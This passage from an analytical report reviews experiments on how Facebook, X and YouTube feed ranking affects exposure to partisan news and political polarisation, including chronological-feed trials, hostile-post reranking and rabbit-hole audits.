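Messing seems right about the average, since González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting whole websites understates segregation. The reply is still a good reason not to conclude that ranking has no effect. Both sides have had ties to Meta, Facebook's owner. Messing worked at Facebook until January 2020, and the 2020 election project was a collaboration between academics and Meta researchers, though Meta could not block publication.

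Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found clearer evidence of filtering by running an experiment. In early 2018, Levy invited randomly chosen Facebook users to subscribe to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets, then recorded some of their feeds with a browser extension. People saw many more posts from the new outlets if those outlets were on their own side. Levy breaks the number of posts down like this:

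posts seen from the new outlets = outlets subscribed to × share of the feed each one gets × total posts seen

Suppose that Ann and Beth each see 1,000 posts. Ann is offered opposing outlets and subscribes to two, each supplying 1 per cent of her posts, so she sees 20 posts from them. Beth is offered outlets on her own side and subscribes to three, each supplying 2 per cent of her posts, so she sees 60. The extra subscription alone would account for 10 of the 40 additional posts Beth sees, and the larger share per outlet alone would account for 20. The remaining 10 come from the two combined, because the extra outlet also supplies the larger share.

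In the real data, people subscribed to fewer opposing outlets, and they seem to have used Facebook a little less after Levy offered them those outlets. But Levy found that the main reason for the gap was the share of the feed that Facebook gave each outlet. If Ann never clicks on opposing outlets' posts, a system that predicts clicks will show her fewer of them, so Facebook's software can produce such a gap without looking at anyone's politics.

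Levy found much more filtering than the larger studies did, partly because people rarely subscribe to an opposing outlet unless someone suggests it, and those who do so unprompted may be keen to read it. Among participants who received no offer, the feed was no more one-sided than the outlets they had already chosen. In Levy's figures, 17 per cent of the partisan news in their feeds came from the other side, compared with 19 per cent when they visited news sites in other ways. Facebook's ranking may therefore mainly hinder people who are trying to broaden their reading and hardly affect the rest.

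On Twitter, too, much depends on whom people follow. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) used automated accounts that behaved identically except that each began by following a different news source. The politics of those early connections strongly affected what the accounts later saw, while the news feed itself showed no strong or consistent bias. In Milli and colleagues' audit, tweets from political opponents made up a larger share of the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one. This is the opposite of a filter bubble, though the ranking probably selected many of those tweets because they made people angry.

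Ranking might also change who is connected to whom. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, reports that a 2018 update to Facebook's algorithm made the network more homophilous, meaning people were more often connected to others like themselves. Users also engaged more with news from their own side. A study that treats each person's friends as fixed and measures only what ranking does with their posts would miss any change in those connections.

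The Facebook figures are also getting old. In 2020, the ranking could show only posts from a user's friends, pages and groups. González-Bailón and Lazer note that Facebook has since added posts that its software selects regardless of whom the user follows.

### What happens when people see more of the other side?

Exposure diversity is the range of viewpoints among the posts a person sees. Experiments that increased it as a remedy for polarisation have had mixed results.

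Nyhan and colleagues took the most direct approach, moving posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of their 23,377 volunteers for three months around the 2020 presidential election. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 53.7 per cent for the other half. The share from opposing sources rose less, from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, because posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the space. The group also saw slightly fewer uncivil posts. They reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, as if making up for the shortage.

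After the election, the two halves did not differ detectably on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme their opinions were. On seven of the eight, the estimated effect was 0.03 standard deviations or less. The researchers also found no effects within particular groups, such as people with strong views or those who had previously seen the most like-minded content.

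This is strong evidence that like-minded posts did little harm from week to week, but the experiment probably removed few political posts. The average volunteer saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If about 7 per cent of the 51 missing posts were political, the share for the median Facebook user, the experiment removed fewer than four political posts a day, during an election that also filled the television news.

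Nyhan and colleagues mention two further limits. Many volunteers had been on Facebook for years, so three months of a different feed may not undo any effects of the old one. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, so the study did not test whether increasing it does harm, which might be greater than any benefit from reducing it.

Levy's experiment instead offered some participants news outlets from the opposing side. About 37,500 people joined, and 17,635 of them answered a second survey about two months later. Levy didn't pay anyone to read the outlets or remind them to. Even so, 48 per cent of those offered opposing outlets subscribed to at least one, compared with 59 per cent of those offered outlets on their own side. The group offered opposing outlets went on to visit those outlets' websites, and some shared their articles.

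The news didn't change participants' opinions. People offered liberal outlets and people offered conservative ones gave nearly identical answers on an index of 20 questions about current issues. But those offered opposing outlets ended up slightly less hostile to the other party than those offered outlets on their own side. The gap between their ratings of the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller, or 0.96 degrees for people who subscribed. Levy estimates that this gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees among Americans between 1996 and 2016, so the 0.58-degree difference equals roughly one to three years of that growth, though it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The effect on Levy's full index of hostility was statistically stronger but just as small, at 0.03 standard deviations.

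The clearest change was in how difficult people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy suggests that participants came to understand the reasoning behind the other side's positions without agreeing with it. A conservative might read that a higher minimum wage would help single parents, still think it would eliminate too many jobs, but be less likely to think its supporters are foolish.

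Levy also estimates that each extra percentage point of opposing news lowered the gap in ratings by about 0.12 degrees. Raising opposing news from 17 to 50 per cent of the partisan news in a feed would therefore lower the gap by about 4 degrees. Raising it only to 19 per cent, the share people chose when they visited news sites in other ways, would lower the gap by about a quarter of a degree. Most of the shortfall from 50 per cent comes from what people like to read, so the ranking is not responsible for all 4 degrees.

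The best-known result on this subject suggests the opposite. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing side, though participants didn't know this when they agreed. They could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about its posts.

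Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance. Only the Republican result therefore supports the claim that opposing views can harden opinions.

The paper also reports that the effect grew with compliance, reaching 0.60 points for the Republicans who paid the most attention. This increase is mostly arithmetic, so it is not good evidence that more exposure did more damage. The method divides the effect on everyone who got the offer by the proportion who complied. Of the 316 Republicans who got the offer, 121, or 38 per cent, answered at least some of the questions correctly, and 0.12 divided by 0.38 gives the reported effect of about 0.31. A stricter definition of compliance lowers the proportion, which raises the estimate. Only 53 people met the strictest definition.

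| | Nyhan and colleagues | Levy | Bail and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook | Facebook | Twitter |
| People in the main analysis | 23,377 | 17,635 | 1,239 |
| Length | Three months | About two months | One month |
| What changed | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Free subscriptions to news outlets | Payment to follow opposing leaders and organisations |
| Opinions on issues | No measurable change | No measurable change | Republicans moved right; no significant change among Democrats |
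| Hostility to the other party | No measurable change | Slightly lower with opposing outlets | Not reported |

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* lists Levy's result as contrary to the Twitter result. Levy offers two explanations for the difference. A politician from the other party is probably more annoying than a newspaper that leans toward that party. Also, people who found the Twitter account infuriating had a financial reason to keep reading it, whereas Levy's participants could scroll past a post or unsubscribe.

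Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. Bail and colleagues say they couldn't identify what caused the hardening. It might have come from seeing more politics of any kind. The politicians and commentators they chose are also more polarised than ordinary members of their parties, and following them is very different from having a neighbour from the other party, the sort of tie that restrains partisanship in Törnberg's account.

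The two Facebook experiments conflict less than the table suggests, because they changed people's feeds in different ways. Nyhan and colleagues mostly replaced like-minded posts with neutral ones, whereas opposing news accounted for most of the effect in Levy's experiment. Levy's effect on hostility was so small that a study could easily miss it, but Nyhan and colleagues say that their sample could detect effects on affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so they would probably have found an effect of that size.

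Choosing to see more from news outlets on the other side can slightly reduce people's hostility towards that side. Filling someone's feed with the other party's most prominent voices is riskier.

### Audits of YouTube's "rabbit hole"

While a filter bubble gives people more of what they already like, a "rabbit hole" gives them increasingly extreme versions of it. In a 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accused YouTube of leading viewers down rabbit holes. She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

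Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review research on YouTube rabbit holes in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They argue that proving rabbit holes exist requires showing both that YouTube recommends videos that fit what a person already likes and that these videos become more extreme as the person keeps watching. Most studies have tested only the first part.

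Researchers can test both possibilities with automated accounts that watch videos and follow the recommendations. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, but the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations. The researchers also estimated how extreme a video was from the politics of the Twitter users who linked to it, which works badly for videos that few people share.

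Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the browsing histories of real people. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, its recommendations soon became moderate too. A rabbit hole that people can leave by watching something else for a while is less worrying than the one Tufekci described, though this may not help people who don't want to leave.

Brown and colleagues had real people log in to their own accounts, but told them which recommendation to click each time, more than 20 times in a row. The recommendations matched each person's politics only modestly, and they leaned slightly right of centre for everyone, including liberals.

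An automated account that clicks according to a fixed rule can show what YouTube would recommend to someone who always clicked that way, but not whether such people exist. Studies of real viewers suggest that recommendations play a smaller role. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other websites. Those who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to read similar material elsewhere.

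In another study, Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined a national survey with browser plug-ins that recorded what people watched. Few people watched extremist channels. Those who did tended to subscribe to them already and were more likely to hold hostile attitudes towards women. YouTube therefore probably wasn't constantly pushing extremist videos at unsuspecting people, but its recommendations may have led some viewers to the channels before they subscribed.

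Ribeiro and colleagues found signs of such a path in the comments of nearly 6 million users. People who had commented on moderately fringe YouTube channels often went on to comment on far-right ones, which YouTube frequently recommended to viewers of the fringe channels. It didn't recommend far-right channels directly from mainstream news. But the comments don't show whether recommendations caused the shift, and people whose views were already moving to the right might have followed the same path without them.

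YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so later audits cannot test the system Tufekci described in her 2018 article. This makes it harder to establish whether she was right at the time.

### An imitation YouTube

Even a perfect audit couldn't show whether recommended videos change anyone's mind. To test this, Liu and colleagues built their own version of YouTube, with videos and recommendations from the real site, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. The first was about gun control and the other three about the minimum wage.

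In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue and came back a week later to watch videos on a site. The site showed them a first video, then let them choose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. They could skip the rest of a video after 30 seconds. People with liberal or conservative views on the issue started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

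Half of the recommendation lists were "balanced", with two videos from the same side as the one just watched and two from the other. The rest were "slanted", with three from the same side and one from the other. This was a stronger slant than the researchers had found on YouTube itself.

The slanted lists had a limited effect on what people chose. Conservatives given slanted lists chose 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than conservatives given balanced ones, while liberals given slanted lists chose 6 points more than liberals given balanced ones. Both liberals and conservatives also picked videos from their own side somewhat more often than they would have by choosing at random.

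Those effects are small because each slanted list favoured the side of the video just watched. Suppose that a liberal starts with a liberal video and then picks at random from each list. The first list has three liberal videos and one conservative one, so her first pick has a 75 per cent chance of being liberal. But if she picks the conservative video, three of the next four videos are conservative. The chance of a liberal pick therefore falls to about 63 per cent for the second pick, 56 for the third and 53 for the fourth. The average is 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for balanced lists, which amounts to about half an extra liberal video over four picks.

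Attitudes hardly moved. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the differences between slanted and balanced lists were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. For comparison, the average would shift by 0.04 if 16 per cent of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question. The researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarisation or on trust in the media.

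The videos themselves could persuade people a little. Among moderates with slanted lists, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. With balanced lists, where the first video didn't lead to more of the same, there was no clear difference. This suggests the experiments were sensitive enough to detect an effect of watching one side's videos, but the slant alone changed too little of what people watched to produce a detectable one.

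The fourth experiment removed that weakness by giving people no choice of videos. Liu and colleagues showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable extra effect on anyone's opinions. Among moderates, only the political slant of the series, liberal or conservative, made a difference. They also doubt that increasingly extreme series are common on YouTube. When they used transcripts to measure how extreme real YouTube videos were, they found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

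People in the first three experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, which seems very short compared with years on YouTube, but Liu and colleagues argue that it is long for an experiment on persuasion. In comparable studies published in the same journal over ten years, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many found clear effects. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a few videos to transform a viewer, but it doesn't address slow changes. A shift of 0.01 per session would be too small for these experiments to detect, yet if each session added that much and the effects lasted, ten sessions would move someone a tenth of the way across the scale. Such effects often fade, so the total might be much smaller, but finding out would take a longer experiment.

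Large effects on a small number of susceptible people could also barely change the average. If one viewer in a hundred moved halfway across the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005. More than 2.1 billion people log in to YouTube every month, and 1 per cent of them is 21 million. Even if most of those 21 million didn't become extremists, the number who did could be alarming. Liu and colleagues looked for stronger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but the people most at risk may differ from others in ways that a survey doesn't record.

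The choice of issues also matters, because most Americans have heard the arguments about guns many times. For good ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues didn't show people videos promoting white nationalism or vaccine conspiracies, the kinds of material that worried Tufekci. Many viewers know less about those subjects.

The imitation site also based its recommendations on the video just watched, not on the person's earlier viewing. This makes it a poor guide to short-video feeds such as TikTok. These feeds play the next video automatically, as in the fourth experiment, but they choose it based on hundreds of earlier videos that the person watched or skipped. They could therefore find the one viewer in a hundred who responds to extreme material and keep showing that person more of it, which Liu and colleagues' site could not do.

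## What happens to people's politics when their feed's ranking is changed?

Researchers can control every recommendation on an imitation site, but people use it for minutes rather than years. To learn what ranking does in ordinary use, researchers have to change people's own feeds on real platforms and question them days or weeks later. Three such experiments seem to have conflicting results. When Facebook and Instagram users switched from ranked feeds to chronological ones, their political attitudes didn't measurably change. When X users switched from chronological feeds to ranked ones, their opinions moved to the right, but their feelings about the parties stayed the same. When researchers moved only hostile posts up or down X's feed, people's feelings about the other party changed within days.

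### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Some critics of ranking want platforms to go back to chronological feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested this idea around the 2020 US election for a study called *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They gave some volunteers a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the normal ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as Nyhan and colleagues' test of like-minded posts. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce both ideological and affective polarisation, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

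People spent less time on their feed when it was chronological. The volunteers were keen users, and those with normal ranking spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). That is about a fifth less time than the group with normal ranking. Some people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

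The posts they saw on Facebook also changed. In this table, the figures marked "about" come from applying the centre's reported percentage changes to the shares under normal ranking.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Normal ranking | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Posts from opposing sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political posts | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
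| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | about 1.8% |

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained fewer posts from both political sides and more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. It also contained more political posts, many more posts from untrustworthy sources, and far fewer uncivil posts. On Instagram, political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources increased by less, and uncivil posts didn't decrease.

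These figures are shares of a feed that people spent less time reading. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to the time spent, someone who would have seen 100 posts under normal ranking saw about 79. On that assumption, the number of political posts fell slightly, from 13.5 to about 12, even though their share rose. Uncivil posts fell from 3.2 to 1.4, and untrustworthy ones rose from 2.6 to 3.5.

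After three months, the two groups didn't differ significantly in ideological polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. The study was large enough for the lack of a significant difference to be informative. With 11,500 people in each group, a simple comparison of feeling-thermometer ratings would have a margin of error of about 0.6 degrees. The real margin was probably wider, because Guess and colleagues weighted their volunteers to resemble Facebook's users as a whole.

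The researchers suggest that three months may have been too short. They also point out that the volunteers' friends still had ranked feeds, so ranking still influenced what those friends saw and shared. The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, add that people get political information from many other places.

The same team also removed all reshared posts from some volunteers' Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 per cent. Again, polarisation did not change significantly, although the volunteers knew less about the news.

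### The emergency changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's usual ranking changed during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranking that was stricter about untrustworthy sources than Facebook's usual one. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

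Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent while the emergency changes may have been in force. If the changes cut untrustworthy posts by that much throughout the experiment, such posts would have made up 3.4 per cent of the ranked feed without the changes (2.6 divided by 0.76), instead of 2.6 per cent. They made up 4.4 per cent of the chronological feed, so slightly over half of the gap between the two feeds would remain.

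That calculation is rough, partly because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently. The drop began around election day, about halfway through the experiment, which suggests a smaller correction. But Bagchi and colleagues suspect that election rumours were spreading more widely at the time, which would have hidden part of the drop.

Guess and colleagues did warn in the original paper that the results might differ "if a different content ranking system were used". That warning is a reason not to apply their findings to every possible ranking, but it didn't mention that the comparison group's ranking had changed during the study.

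The criticism matters most for the claim that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the polarisation result less, because Bagchi and colleagues offer no evidence that attitudes would have changed under the usual ranking. Even with the emergency changes, uncivil posts were nearly twice as common in the ranked feed as in the chronological one. But if Facebook's usual ranking is more polarising than the emergency version, this experiment could not have detected the difference.

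Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a company could improve its ranking while researchers are watching and then change it back, though they don't show that Meta did this. Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to assess its independence, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had influenced the research agenda. Running an experiment without the company's help removes that influence, although the company can still change its ranking partway through.

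### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so researchers could run an experiment by paying people to use one or the other. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each of them to a feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 per cent had previously used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24 per cent had used the chronological one.

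Random assignment therefore created four groups. One switched the ranking on, one switched it off, and the other two kept the feed they already had. The table shows the share of each group that gave each answer, except in the row on Republican priorities, which shows an average score. The last row covers only people who shared their account names.

| | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched ranking on (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Switched ranking off (1,841) |
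|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

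People who switched the ranking on gave more conservative answers than those who stayed with the chronological feed, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. People who switched the ranking off gave much the same answers as those who kept it. Neither change altered affective polarisation. On a measure combining it with party loyalty, the effects were −0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations.

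The positive result is based on only 1,206 people, 626 who kept the chronological feed and 580 who switched the ranking on. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

The difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and off is fairly secure, however, because more than three times as many people started with it on. Based on the published figures, the effect of switching it off was probably between −0.03 and 0.06, where negative numbers mean a move to the left. If switching it off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the figure should have been about −0.12.

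People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7 against 20.9 per cent). In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller suggests that they may have found switching inconvenient. Gauthier and colleagues checked how much selective dropout could have distorted the results and concluded that it did not explain them. Another weakness is that the researchers mostly relied on participants' word that they had used the assigned feed. About 85 per cent said they did so always or most of the time.

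A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts hardly differed (33.0 and 32.0 per cent). The feeds differed much more in the kinds of account they showed. News organisations supplied only 11.3 per cent of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 26.7 per cent in the chronological one. Political activists had a larger share of the ranked feed (27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5), as did entertainment accounts (51.6 per cent, compared with 42.4).

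People who switched the ranking on saw much less news and more posts from activists and entertainers. Any of these changes could have influenced their opinions. Möller considers the loss of news especially worrying because it meant these readers saw less material that journalists had checked.

The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the ranking promotes whatever political content attracts the most engagement, which in this case happened to be more conservative. On another platform or in another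 country, the same process might push opinions to the left.

The move to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. That would raise ideological polarisation on these issues by widening the distance between the parties, but it would not raise affective polarisation. If everyone had moved equally, the distance would have stayed the same. However, the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

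### Why switching off doesn't undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. If a user follows an account they discovered through X's ranked feed, its posts continue to appear after the user switches to the chronological feed.

Following a few new accounts can greatly change a chronological feed. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, so her chronological feed has 100 daily posts. On the ranked feed, she finds and follows four activists who each post ten times a day. When she returns to the chronological feed, 40 of its 140 daily posts, or 29 per cent, come from activists she found through the ranking.

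The data fit this explanation. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not liberal accounts or news organisations. In a chronological feed at the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for those who had stayed chronological. There was no such difference before the experiment. People who switched the ranking off kept following much the same accounts as those who left it on.

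The evidence on which accounts people followed comes from fewer people than the opinion results. Only 270 of those who switched the ranking on shared their account names, so the increase of 3.7 percentage points in following conservative accounts amounts to about ten people. Because Gauthier and colleagues didn't assign anyone to follow activists, they also can't show that the new accounts, rather than something else in the ranked feed, changed people's opinions.

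The asymmetry might instead come from differences between the two groups of users. Those who had begun with the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who had chosen to avoid the ranked feed may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. They may, for example, value control over what they read and react differently when they lose it.

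Many of them had probably also used the ranked feed before, since it was the default. The experiment therefore didn't measure a first encounter with ranking. If ranking has lasting effects, these users may already have felt some of them before the study, and the effect on a newcomer could be larger. Alternatively, the lasting effects may be weak enough that years of choosing one's own accounts can undo them.

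If lasting effects do explain the asymmetry, ranking could also have changed Facebook and Instagram users' politics before the study began. These users had already used ranked feeds, so Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of switching ranking off, and they didn't measure any earlier effect of ranking. Their finding is comparable to the lack of change among the 3,759 X users who had begun with the ranked feed.

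This explanation is harder to apply to Facebook. In 2020, Facebook's feed didn't yet include outside recommendations, so it couldn't introduce people to strangers as directly as X's did. Ranking could still have influenced which pages people discovered through friends' posts, but Gauthier and colleagues have no data on this. They point to a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. The result fits their explanation because leaving removes the posts from accounts people already follow as well as the ranking, but it also removes everything else on Facebook.

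Möller interprets the X results more modestly. Television and newspapers also influence which issues people consider important, and they too are less likely to change stable attitudes such as party loyalty. On this interpretation, X's ranking has roughly the kind of influence expected of a news source, and seven weeks of it would be unlikely to make people hate their opponents.

### Moving only the hostile posts

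Replacing a whole feed changes the insults, news and jokes people see at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed how often people saw one kind of political post. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

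They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. A browser extension intercepted each batch of posts before it appeared on screen, and a language model checked the political ones for eight features:

- dislike of the opposing party's supporters
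- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with opponents
- refusal to accept facts that favour the other side

The researchers counted a post as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" if it had at least four of these features. This report calls such posts hostile posts. They made up about a third of the political posts and 10.6 per cent of all posts in participants' feeds.

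For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others'. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. When pushing a post down, the extension used this rule:

places moved = original position × number of features × 10

A post in third place with five of the eight features would move down 150 places. People could still reach it if they scrolled far enough, but few did. Roughly every 30 posts, the extension added one of the most hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics in the previous 24 hours.

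On the day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did. People who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals about three years or slightly more of the long-term trend in such ratings in the United States. They detected no difference in the effects between Democrats and Republicans.

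Hostile posts also affected people's moods. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of them felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 5 points angrier. Sadness changed similarly, by about 4 points. By the end of the study, neither group reported significantly different emotions over the week as a whole, so the mood changes were probably brief.

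The two thermometer results were almost equal in size and opposite in direction, although one change to the feeds was much larger than the other. Participants normally saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Pushing hostile posts down reduced that number by 91 per cent, or about 15 posts, while adding hostile posts increased it by only 23 per cent, or about 4. If both estimates are right, each added post affected thermometer scores about four times as much as each removed post. The added posts were unusually hostile, which may explain some of this difference.

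Chance could explain the rest, because neither effect is precisely estimated. The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for fewer hostile posts and from 0.17 to 4.79 for more, so either effect could be close to zero. But the two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes them more convincing together than either would be alone.

Participants might also have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly. But 74 per cent said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

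A drop in political content overall is harder to rule out as the cause. By a rough calculation, removing hostile posts also reduced the political share of the feed from 32 per cent to about 24 per cent, as other posts moved up to fill the space. The control group's feeds had no such reduction. A fairer test of hostility would remove the same number of polite political posts from another group's feeds and compare the results.

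The experiment on reshared posts gives a little evidence that politics alone isn't responsible, because it reduced political content on Facebook by nearly a fifth without affecting polarisation. But political posts were much rarer there, so the reduction amounted to fewer than three in every hundred of all posts.

Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect during an unusually heated campaign and did not check whether people's feelings returned to normal after the study. A company that adopted such a ranking would keep it running, so the effect would not need to persist without it. Longer studies, such as Stray and colleagues' six-month test of alternative rankings, could show whether the benefit continues over months.

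### Can all three results be right?

| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
| Length of the change | Three months | Seven weeks | Seven days |
| What changed | Ranked feed to chronological | Ranking on or off | Position and number of hostile posts |
| Opinions on issues | No measurable change | Moved right when ranking went on; no change when it went off | Not reported |
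| Feelings about the parties | No measurable change | No measurable change | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other side |

The apparent disagreement between the experiments about feelings towards the parties largely disappears when we account for how many hostile posts each one removed or added. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly 10 posts in 100, and warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees, or about 0.2 degrees for each post removed per hundred.

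Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed probably changes far fewer hostile posts. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the share of political tweets hostile to the other side was 8 percentage points higher in the ranked feed. If about a third of the feed is political, as in Piccardi and colleagues' study, ranking adds between two and three hostile posts per hundred. At 0.2 of a degree each, these would cool people's feelings towards the other party by about half a degree, which is less than 0.03 of the 22-degree standard deviation. Gauthier and colleagues' combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarisation had a margin of error of roughly that size, so they could easily have missed such an effect.

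On Facebook, the chronological feed removed only 1.4 uncivil posts per hundred. By the same arithmetic, this would warm people's feelings by about 0.3 of a degree, which is too little for that experiment to detect. The chronological feed also contained a larger share of political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, which might have offset some of the benefit.

These calculations assume that each hostile post has the same effect whichever platform it appears on, and they mix three definitions of hostility, so we can't use them to determine the true size of the effect. But they show that hostile posts could worsen people's feelings towards their opponents even though switching to a chronological feed makes no measurable difference.

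The same arithmetic limits how much of the harm we can blame on ranking. Most of the hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved down the feed would probably have appeared in a chronological feed too, because people follow accounts that write them. The experiment's control groups used X's ordinary ranked feed, so it shows what a different ranking could achieve but doesn't measure how much harm X's ranking had already caused.

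Piccardi and colleagues think that engagement-based ranking probably amplifies hostile posts, because political posts in their study got more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Ranking these feeds by engagement would therefore tend to show people more politics, but there is no clear reason to expect it to favour the most hostile political posts.

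## What do experiments on individual readers leave out?

In 2020, Guess and colleagues gave about 11,500 volunteers a chronological Facebook feed, but almost everyone those volunteers knew kept the ranked one. The United States had at least 208 million Facebook users, so if the volunteers were scattered at random, one with 300 friends had about a 1 in 60 chance of knowing anyone else in the group. The volunteers' friends, and the politicians and pages they followed, kept writing for an audience with ranked feeds.

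The experiment therefore measured this:

effect on one reader = outcome if only that reader's feed changes − outcome if nobody's changes

Anyone deciding how a platform should work needs to know something else:

effect on the platform = outcome if everyone's feed changes − outcome if nobody's changes

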